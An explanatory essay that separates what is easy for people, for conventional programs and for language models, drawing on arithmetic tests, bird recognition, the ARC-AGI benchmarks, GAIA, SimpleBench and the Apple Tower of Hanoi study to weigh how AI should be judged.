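# What counts as an easy task when judging AI

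## What "easy" can mean for a person, a program and a language model

People often judge artificial intelligence (AI) by easy tasks. If a system fails at something simple, they doubt its harder achievements, and if it gets every simple thing right, they trust it with more. But whether a task is easy depends on who or what is doing it. Most people recognise a bird in a photograph at a glance but need paper to multiply two 13-digit numbers. An ordinary computer program multiplies the numbers instantly, but for decades no programmer could write one that reliably recognised the bird. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit neither pattern. A claim that AI has solved the easy problems, or that it still fails at them, can therefore be true or false depending on what "easy" means.

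### How the three solvers work

People do some things by perception and others by deliberate steps. Recognizing a shape as a bird takes no conscious effort, and hardly anyone could state the rules they use to do it. To do long multiplication, people apply explicit rules they learned at school, one at a time, and write down the intermediate results because they can hold only a few in mind.

A conventional program is a set of explicit instructions that a programmer writes and a computer carries out. The computer does not tire or lose its place, so a correct program for long multiplication gives the right product every time. But programmers can only write such a program for a task whose rules they can state.

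A language model is also software, but nobody wrote its rules. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which its developers set by training. They first feed the network enormous amounts of text and adjust it until it predicts the next token well. A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word, that the model reads or writes as one unit. Long numbers are also split into tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how language models add, explains that OpenAI's GPT-5 receives them in groups of three digits, so 1234567 arrives as 123, 456 and 7. In later stages, the developers train the model on tasks such as following instructions, solving mathematical problems and writing code. The finished model answers by producing one token after another. Many current models write out their working, usually called reasoning,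 before giving the answer.

What a model can do depends heavily on what its training contained. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two small networks of the same design to multiply four-digit numbers. The first network's training data contained only questions and answers. It got fewer than 1% of the products right, and making it six times deeper did not help. The second network's training data also included the intermediate steps at first. The researchers gradually removed these until only questions and answers remained, and this network got every product right.

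Developers can also let a model run code, search or call other software, which is called tool use. This makes it harder to say what is easy for a model, because some of the work happens outside it.

### Several measures under one word

"Easy" is ambiguous even when it is clear who or what is doing the task. For people, it may mean that most of them succeed, that they succeed quickly, that the work feels effortless, or that it needs little schooling. A task is often easy in one of these senses but not in another. An adult can read a sentence in a second or two with no felt effort, but only after years of school. Adding up fifty prices needs only primary-school arithmetic, but it is slow and dull. Behavioural economists use such chores, called real-effort tasks, in their experiments. They traditionally count addition among the demanding ones and counting the zeros in a display among the less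 demanding. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on a set of these tasks. The models averaged 100% accuracy on addition, while counting zeros exposed a weakness in reading images.

For software, "easy" may mean that the program is short, that it runs fast, or that a programmer can write it quickly. A few lines of code can factor a number by trying every possible divisor, but they would take many billions of years on a 300-digit number. A route planner answers in a second but took years to build.

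The obvious measure of how easy a task is for a language model is its success rate, but the number of tokens it uses is another. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) treats reasoning tokens as equivalent to human response time. On dilemmas about moderating offensive posts, the models tended to reason at greater length about the comparisons that took people longer. Using more tokens does not always bring more success. In an arithmetic test reported in Mohsenvand's *Sketchpad* (2026), a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 15 of 20 two-digit products right when it answered directly. With reasoning switched on, it got three right, and on each of the other 17 it used its whole allowance of 32,768 tokens without finishing.

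How hard a task is also depends on its size. Adding two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n* steps, one for each column, while long multiplication takes *n* × *n* products of single digits. Doubling the length of the numbers therefore doubles the work of addition and quadruples that of multiplication. The work grows much faster in some other tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver that succeeds at one size may fail at the next, even though the rule is the same.

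Three narrower terms keep the solvers apart:

- A task is **human-easy** if most people in a stated group do it correctly, with little time or training.
- A task is **software-easy** if a short conventional program with explicit rules does it correctly and quickly.
- A task is **model-easy** if a stated AI model does it correctly nearly every time under stated conditions.

These definitions depend on stating exactly which people or which model setup they refer to. Ten-year-olds and accountants are different groups, and Qwen3.5-0.8B with and without reasoning is in effect two different solvers. For models, researchers usually settle such details with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems.

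### Multiplying two 13-digit numbers

Multiplying two 13-digit numbers by hand takes 13 × 13 = 169 single-digit products, plus the carrying and the addition of thirteen rows. Each step is human-easy for anyone who has finished primary school, but the whole task is not. At two seconds each, the digit products alone take nearly six minutes, and mistakes accumulate. Someone who gets each product right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 43% chance of getting all 169 right. The Indian mental calculator Shakuntala Devi may be an exception. Guinness World Records' *Human computation* reports that she multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds in London in 1980, but also that some experts refuse to believe it because no other mental calculator has come close under supervision. Even if the record is genuine, one prodigy's feat is not evidence of what is easy for people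 in general.

For a program, multiplying two 13-digit numbers is about as easy as tasks get, provided the software can handle a product of 25 or 26 digits. Python can do it in a single line because its whole numbers can be of any length. JavaScript's ordinary numbers are exact only up to about nine quadrillion, which has 16 digits. This limit affected *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test of 67 language models on multiplying numbers of up to nine digits. JavaScript had rounded the expected answer to the hardest problem, so a model that gave the exact product could have been marked wrong. In a corrected run in June 2026, three newer models got everything right.

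What is easy for a language model has changed quickly. In November 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng told AIhub, in *Why ChatGPT struggles with math*, that OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled to multiply four-digit numbers and its newer reasoning model, o1, struggled with numbers longer than nine digits. Two years later Mohsenvand asked a range of models for 120 products of numbers between 2 and 20 digits long, using a high reasoning setting for the leading ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes. The description of the test mentions no tools. Results for the longer numbers varied widely among models that anyone can download.

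| Products right, out of 20 | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon (each) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 | 6 | 7 |

Thirteen digits falls between the first two columns, so the task is very probably model-easy for the top four systems and not for the bottom two. The systems also failed in different ways. At 20 digits, gpt-oss-120b ran out of tokens on all 17 products it missed, while Gemma finished its calculation on all 15 it missed but gave a wrong number.

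How easy a task is depends as much on the instructions as on the model. Bie and colleagues asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers and "write just the answer". Addition takes far fewer steps than multiplication, but most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. One version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, and it did much better because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum. Its remaining errors came when it skipped the script or miscopied the result. When a model can run code, the test measures whether it uses the right tool and reports the answer accurately, which is still useful to know, but no longer whether it can do arithmetic itself.

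### Recognising a bird

In "Tasks", a 2014 strip from the webcomic xkcd, a man asks a programmer for a photo app that checks whether the user is in a national park. She says this is an easy lookup that will take a few hours. He also wants the app to check whether the photo is of a bird, and she says she will need "a research team and five years" for that. According to a note attached to the strip, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, assigned some undergraduates in the 1960s to make a computer identify the objects in a scene, and expected them to finish over the summer.

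The requests sound alike to the man in the strip, and the bird may even sound simpler. People can spot a bird almost instantly. In an experiment reported in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (Macé, Joubert and colleagues, 2009), 18 volunteers who were not bird experts saw photographs for 26 milliseconds each. Half the pictures showed a bird, a quarter showed another animal and the rest showed no animal. The volunteers had to lift a finger from a button whenever they saw a bird. They were right 95.6% of the time, and their correct responses to birds took 434 milliseconds on average. When they lifted the finger wrongly, the picture nearly always showed another animal.

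Checking whether the photo was taken in a park was easy for the programmer because other people had already done the work. Satellites supply the photo's coordinates and map-makers have drawn the park boundaries, so the program only has to compare the two. No comparable rule exists for recognising birds, which may be swimming, flying, half hidden or a speck in the distance. This is a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception is harder to engineer than calculation. As late as 2012, *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* described rapid object recognition, which is effortless for people, as still posing major challenges for computer vision.

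When the strip appeared, the five years of work it predicted for recognizing birds were already well under way. About a month later, the photo-sharing company Flickr put a working version of the app online. As Flickr's *Introducing* explains, the park half was a location lookup, and the bird half used a neural network that the company had trained on millions of images. The early layers of such a network respond to lines and corners, later ones to shapes such as eyes and beaks, and the last of these to heads and wings. The result then goes to more than a thousand yes-or-no classifiers, one of them for birds. Flickr said the bird detector took "less than 5 years to build", as quoted in *1425*, the strip's page on the fan site explain xkcd, but the company still called the problem hard.

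In *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described checking whether a photo shows a bird as trivially easy with any of several ready-made models, including language models that accept images. Researchers have moved on to naming the species. *MAviS* (2026) argues that general-purpose models still have trouble at that level of detail, and offers a benchmark of more than 25,000 questions about birds, built on a dataset covering over 1,000 species. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on similar questions. Few people could answer those questions either, and many now photograph the bird and let Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, suggest a name.

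Bird recognition is now model-easy, though it still isn't software-easy. A programmer can add it to an app with a few lines of code, but those lines only pass the photo to a trained network. The information about what birds look like is stored in values that training produced, and nobody can yet write it out as a short list of rules.

### Why "machine-easy" is two ideas

People sometimes call a task "machine-easy", or say that computers find it easy. The phrase was clear enough while all computer systems followed explicit rules, but it now covers two properties that a task can have separately. Recognising a bird is model-easy but not software-easy. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is software-easy, but gpt-oss-120b got it right three times in 20. In 2024 Willison found it odd that language models were computer systems and yet "terrible at maths". A large model can be bad at arithmetic even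 though its chips perform billions of multiplications for every token it writes, because those multiplications serve to predict the next token and none of them need be the one the user asked about. "Machine-easy" is therefore clear only if the writer says whether the machine is a program with explicit rules or a trained model and, if it is a model, which one and with what tools.

An employer testing whether a model can take over an office job might choose tasks that people in that office do without trouble. An engineer testing whether the same model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake might prefer a task that a ten-line program does perfectly, because the right answer is then certain. Both would call their test easy, and the same model could pass one and fail the other. This leaves open which sense of "easy" should count when people judge AI, and for what purpose.

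## The case for judging AI by tasks that people find easy

The best-known advocate of tests that people find easy is François Chollet, a computer scientist who published a set of coloured-grid puzzles for AI in 2019. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs these puzzles and their successors as a series of benchmarks. The foundation wants to know how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It argues that puzzles an untrained adult can solve in a few minutes are a better measure of this than a doctoral examination.

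### Intelligence as learning something new

The argument rests on the difference between having a skill and being able to acquire one. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn anything else. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, gives this as his reason for defining intelligence as the ability to learn new things. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about law and physics, so a high mark on an expert exam in either subject may reflect what the model has stored and be a poor guide to how it would handle something unfamiliar. In posts quoted in the forum discussion *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, Chollet describes intelligence as the ability to adapt to situations that neither evolution nor past experience has prepared the solver for.

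Chollet therefore needed tasks on which extra knowledge would not help. His puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that a shape can be symmetrical or have an inside. Children typically acquire these ideas before the age of four. If untrained people can solve such a puzzle at first sight, it requires no expertise and its examples contain enough information to solve it. If a model with far more stored knowledge then fails, it must lack something else, which Chollet thinks is the ability to learn efficiently from a few examples.

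He turned this into a criterion in December 2024, writing in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise new tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Kamradt calls this an observational definition and also states the converse, that AGI has not arrived as long as anyone can find problems that people can do and AI cannot.

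Under this criterion, one sound example of a task that people find easy and AI fails is enough to rule out AGI, but no number of passed tests can confirm it, because someone may still devise a task that AI fails. Chollet accepted this, and wrote in the same post that passing his test "does not equate to achieving AGI". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the foundation's method as a loop of building a test that is easy for people and hard for AI, waiting for AI to improve, and building another.

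### How the ARC-AGI tests work

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, have the same format. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and gets two attempts to draw the result of applying it to a new grid.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe one puzzle in which coloured rectangles with holes act as a key to the colours of other shapes. A person might solve it in these steps:

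1. Compare the grids in each example, and see that some shapes have changed colour.
2. Look for whatever decides the new colour, and find that shapes with the same number of holes always get the same one.
3. Notice that the rectangles have different numbers of holes too, and that a shape takes the colour of the rectangle that matches it. If the rectangle with two holes is red, every shape with two holes turns red.
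4. Read the key in the new grid, count the holes in each shape and colour it in.

This takes only counting and matching, but the rectangles have that meaning only in this puzzle, so the solver has to work it out on the spot. Chollet and his co-authors found that such improvised symbols were a major challenge for the leading AI systems of the time. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also tend to combine several rules, while a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has one, such as "objects fall down".

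ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The foundation instructs a model to win the game and to reply with its next action. The first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

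The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model that completes a level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the human baseline, with a small capped bonus for beating that baseline. Later levels count for more. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a model spends reasoning between moves doesn't affect its score.

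A model can therefore complete some levels and still get a low score. But the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% has completed at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight.

### GAIA and SimpleBench

*GAIA*, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), also tests AI assistants on tasks that people find easy, but in a different sense of "easy". Each of its 466 questions has a short, definite answer. Finding the answer may mean searching several websites, opening a spreadsheet and combining what they contain. The steps are simple for a person but take minutes, and many require tools. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%. An assistant can fail a question by losing track of one step, even if it could do each step separately.

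SimpleBench needs no tools and has 213 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions and everyday situations that depend on space, time or social cues. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark's creators aimed for questions that people would find relatively easy but the models of the time would not. It comes closest to testing what people usually mean by common sense. Unlike ARC-AGI, it relies on experience of the everyday world, so a model may fail because it lacks knowledge, reasons poorly or falls for the trick.

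### Easy for which people?

All these tests depend on the claim that people find the tasks easy, but the evidence for that varies considerably. The early evidence for ARC-AGI-1 came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles that decide the official scores and between them solved every one. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) later tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles, and they averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. The private puzzles were no easier than the public ones, and contest scores suggested they may have been harder. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore mean nearly perfect or about two-thirds right, depending on which group's scores are used.

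The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 far more thoroughly. It paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions, plus $5 for each one they solved. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and it went into the scored sets only if at least two of them solved it. On the final puzzles, 66% of attempts at a test grid succeeded, which Kamradt gives as the average person's score. Puzzles that most people solved easily went into the public training set, which does not count towards a model's score.

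For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two completed every level the first time they played. Six or more did so on many games. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

Requiring only two of ten testers to complete a game is a low bar for calling it "easy". If only one person in five can complete a game, the chance that at least two of ten random testers complete it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 62%. The game would probably qualify as easy even though 80% of people cannot complete it.

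The foundation also says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true of the testers as a group, though no single tester had to solve them all. The human baseline in the scoring formula comes only from people who completed the level. If four or five of the ten testers did, the baseline is the third-fastest result. Anyone who gave up halfway through a game would score well below 100% on it.

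The foundation can reasonably reply that the rule is meant to show that a task needs no special training. Two untrained strangers solving a puzzle independently is fair evidence of that. In the ARC-AGI-2 tests, neither occupation nor experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles was clearly related to success. This is enough to support Chollet's main argument that a failing model lacks something other than expertise. It doesn't support Kamradt's stronger statement that "the average human can do these tasks", or establish who the "regular humans" in the criterion are.

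The problem extends well beyond ARC-AGI. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies that compared AI models with people and found widespread shortcomings in how researchers chose, tested and described the people. SimpleBench's human baseline of 84% comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, and Epoch AI calls it provisional. In a group of nine, one unusually careless person can lower the average by several points. A model that scores 80% may therefore be slightly worse than most people at these questions, or better than most.

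### How quickly the gaps closed

AI models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, even though developers had made their models much larger in between. Then OpenAI's o3, one of the first models that reasoned at length before answering, reached 87.5% in December 2024, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. Models took less time to do well on the later tests.

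| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024: 5% | o3 preview, December 2024: 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, May 2025: 3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026: 0.5% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 99.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the 95.8% figure from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz put its score at 79% in November, while Faisal (2026), reporting the foundation's December results in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 81.2%.

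The two setups differ in what the model can remember. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. In the foundation's standard harness, a model's only memory between moves is the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI objected to this design in July 2026. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

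The foundation then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with both the standard and adapted harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapted harness when its reasoning was turned off, far more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Much of Astra's difficulty was evidently in remembering what it had already worked out.

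The standard setup is the fairer way to rank different companies' models because it treats them all alike. For comparing a model with people, the adapted setup seems fairer, because the human testers did not forget their thoughts after each move. OpenAI's settings contain no strategy for playing the games, so the adapted setup also differs from a harness written with particular games in mind. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives an example of such a harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

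In less than six months, AI has closed the gap that ARC-AGI-3 was built to measure, at least on the adapted setup. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But people were still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Human testers played around nine games in a session that paid at most $140 plus the bonuses. If efficiency includes money, Astra had not matched people by the foundation's definition of AGI.

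### General ability or targeted training?

A rising score on a test of learning shows better learning only if the model has not practised for the test. Chollet raised this problem before any model did well on his puzzles. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorization.

OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation that it had trained the December 2024 version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, objects that o3 did not decide to practise these puzzles by itself. It argues that people had to arrange the training, and that a model that needs this for every new skill is not general. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was very probably trained on ARC-AGI data too. Chollet and colleagues found that its reasoning matched numbers in the puzzles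 to the right colours, although the foundation's prompt presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour that each number stands for.

Narrow systems have also done well. The dominant method in the first ARC contest, in 2020, was brute-force search, in which a program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Together, the entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, so conventional programs could already do about half of a test designed to be easy only for people. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) quotes the winner as saying he did not feel his solution "brings us closer to AGI". In 2025, a network with only seven million adjustable values, far too small to be a useful chatbot, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with a system that solved 91.25%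 of the private puzzles without internet access.

A solver can produce the correct grid by relying on a coincidence in the examples rather than the intended rule, and may then fail when someone varies the puzzle. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises AI studies for treating accuracy as a measure of the underlying ability. It compared three reasoning models with people on ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles grouped by concept, to see whether right answers reflected the abstractions behind the puzzles.

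The foundation responds mainly by changing the test. The move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 checked generality, because the puzzles were new but the format stayed the same. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored 53% on the old puzzles and no more than 3% on the new ones, so its skill had not carried over, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The drop somewhat overstates this failure, because the new puzzles are also harder for people. They took the human testers 2.7 minutes on average, while people can often solve the old ones almost at once.

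The designers of ARC-AGI-3 published only 25 games, kept 110 private, and deliberately made the private ones different. Scores on the public games do not count. This was prudent, because Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got nearly perfect scores on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program. At the time, the best verified score on the private games was 7.78%.

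Astra's results come from private games, so it cannot have memorised the answers. But hidden games alone can't rule out that a developer trained the model on thousands of invented games in the same style, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper also counts as overfitting. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability is. The foundation takes a more generous view. Faisal reports that, in its December results, it linked the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration, to recent mathematical proofs by AI, including that of the Riemann hypothesis. These proofs show that the progress extends beyond puzzle games. In mathematics, however, as in the games, a system can check whether it has succeeded. Marcus expects more trouble with open-ended tasks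 in the real world.

On this evidence, a failure is more informative than a pass, because targeted training might partly explain why models pass ARC-AGI-2 but could not have explained why they failed it in 2025.

### Turing's warning and the next test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing discussed an argument from logic that any given machine must answer some questions wrongly or not at all. He thought people who catch a machine in such an error have some reason to feel superior, but he warned against making too much of the feeling. People often give wrong answers themselves, he wrote, and their superiority extends only to "the one machine over which we have scored our petty triumph", so another machine might still do better.

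ARC-AGI's history supports him on both points. The human testers failed a third of their attempts at ARC-AGI-2, and o3's 3% score turned out to show the limits of only o3 and its contemporaries. Chollet himself underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 he and his co-authors wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that by September he was saying progress had been twice as fast as he expected, and that he brought his forecast for AGI forward.

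Turing's warning weakens the conclusions people have drawn from the criterion more than the criterion itself. Turing had in mind a single wrong answer, whereas Chollet's claim is about the AI systems that exist at a given time and rests on whole classes of tasks they fail. If someone said in 2025 that o3 was not generally intelligent because it failed puzzles that untrained people could solve, the success of later models cannot refute that claim, though it did disprove within two years the prediction that language models would never solve such puzzles.

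The criterion is harder to apply now that models do well on all three tests. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as the start of the AGI era, but Constantin notes that the foundation did not claim the score amounted to AGI. By Chollet's standard, the score could not amount to AGI, because people may still be able to devise easy tasks that Astra fails. Nobody can observe that devising such tasks has become impossible, only that people have tried and failed, which is stronger evidence if many people have searched widely. If they do find such a task, it may reveal a serious gap or just a quirk that they found by discarding everything the models got right.

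The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that the test will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones. Most people do not find it easy to invent things. If untrained testers cannot readily do the new tasks either, a model's failure on them would show a limit of AI, but not the kind that Chollet's criterion describes.

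## The case for judging AI by tasks that simple programs do perfectly

Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, compares AI with ordinary software, whereas Chollet's criterion compares it with untrained people. He argues that people invented computers to do large, tedious calculations reliably because people are bad at them. In his view, an AGI worth having would combine that reliability with human adaptability, so a system shouldn't be excused for forgetting to carry the one just because people sometimes forget too. He would not entrust "global infrastructure or the future of humanity" to a system that can't do arithmetic.

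Marcus also cares about software-easy tasks because of an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks handle cases that resemble their training data but tend to fail on cases that don't. A model that solves small versions of a problem may therefore seem to have learned the general method, then fail on a slightly larger version. Tasks with a known program are good for catching this because the tester can increase the size gradually, generate as many new examples as necessary and check every answer exactly, which is rarely possible with questions about law or common sense.

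His main example is the Tower of Hanoi. He says that a bright, patient seven-year-old can learn to solve it, and that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, solved it with a program in 1957. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models could not reliably solve the puzzle with eight discs, which led to a long argument.

### The puzzle and the program

The puzzle has three pegs and *n* discs of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

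The largest disc can go to the third peg only when all the others are on the middle one. This gives a rule for any number of discs:

1. Move the *n* − 1 smaller discs to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disc to the third peg.
3. Move the *n* − 1 smaller discs on top of it.

The first and last steps are the same puzzle with one disc fewer, so the rule applies to them as well, and so on down to a single disc. A first-year student can turn it into five lines of Python:

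```
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print("disc", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves for *n* discs, then *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, and since one disc takes one move, *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. A laptop can print all 32,767 moves in under a second.

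The student can also prove that the program works for every *n*, because if it works for *n* − 1 discs it must work for *n*. Testing a language model can't give that assurance, because a test covers only the sizes somebody tried. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accepts that bigger models may well do better, but says that nobody knows in advance which model is big enough for a problem of a given size, so users have to test everything all the time.

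The puzzle is probably easy for people with three discs but not with eight, at least if the player has to write out all 255 moves without a mistake. Marcus concedes that many people get the eight-disc version wrong. He is therefore holding AI to a standard that most people could not meet. He thinks this is right because people fail mainly for lack of memory, and a computer has plenty.

### What Apple's researchers found

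Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in a shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
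| Blocks World | Restack *n* blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The models had to write out the complete list of moves without tools. A simulator then ran the moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible. The researchers used 25 answers from each model at each size. For most experiments they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

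On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs. The models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left.

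Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm into the prompt. They expected this to help, because following a method should take much less work than finding one, but accuracy collapsed at about the same size as before. Mirzadeh told Marcus that this result was central to the group's case, which was that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent", not that people have no limits.

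### Small errors over many moves

The chance of an error on each move explains part of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing *n* discs without a mistake is *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
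| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi means solving the previous puzzle twice and making one more move, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves half of its seven-disc puzzles should solve about a quarter with eight discs and a sixteenth with nine. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply even though the model works the same way at every size.

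An abrupt collapse does not by itself prove that a model is pattern matching. By the formula above, a solver that follows the right algorithm but slips once in a hundred moves would also collapse abruptly. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) propose that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. But they also give this formula and note that it produces a sharp collapse.

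The same arithmetic makes progress look sudden. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain greatly lengthens the tasks a model can finish. A model with 99% accuracy per move has an even chance of making 69 moves without an error, enough for six discs. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of making 693, enough for nine. A test that scored single moves would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points.

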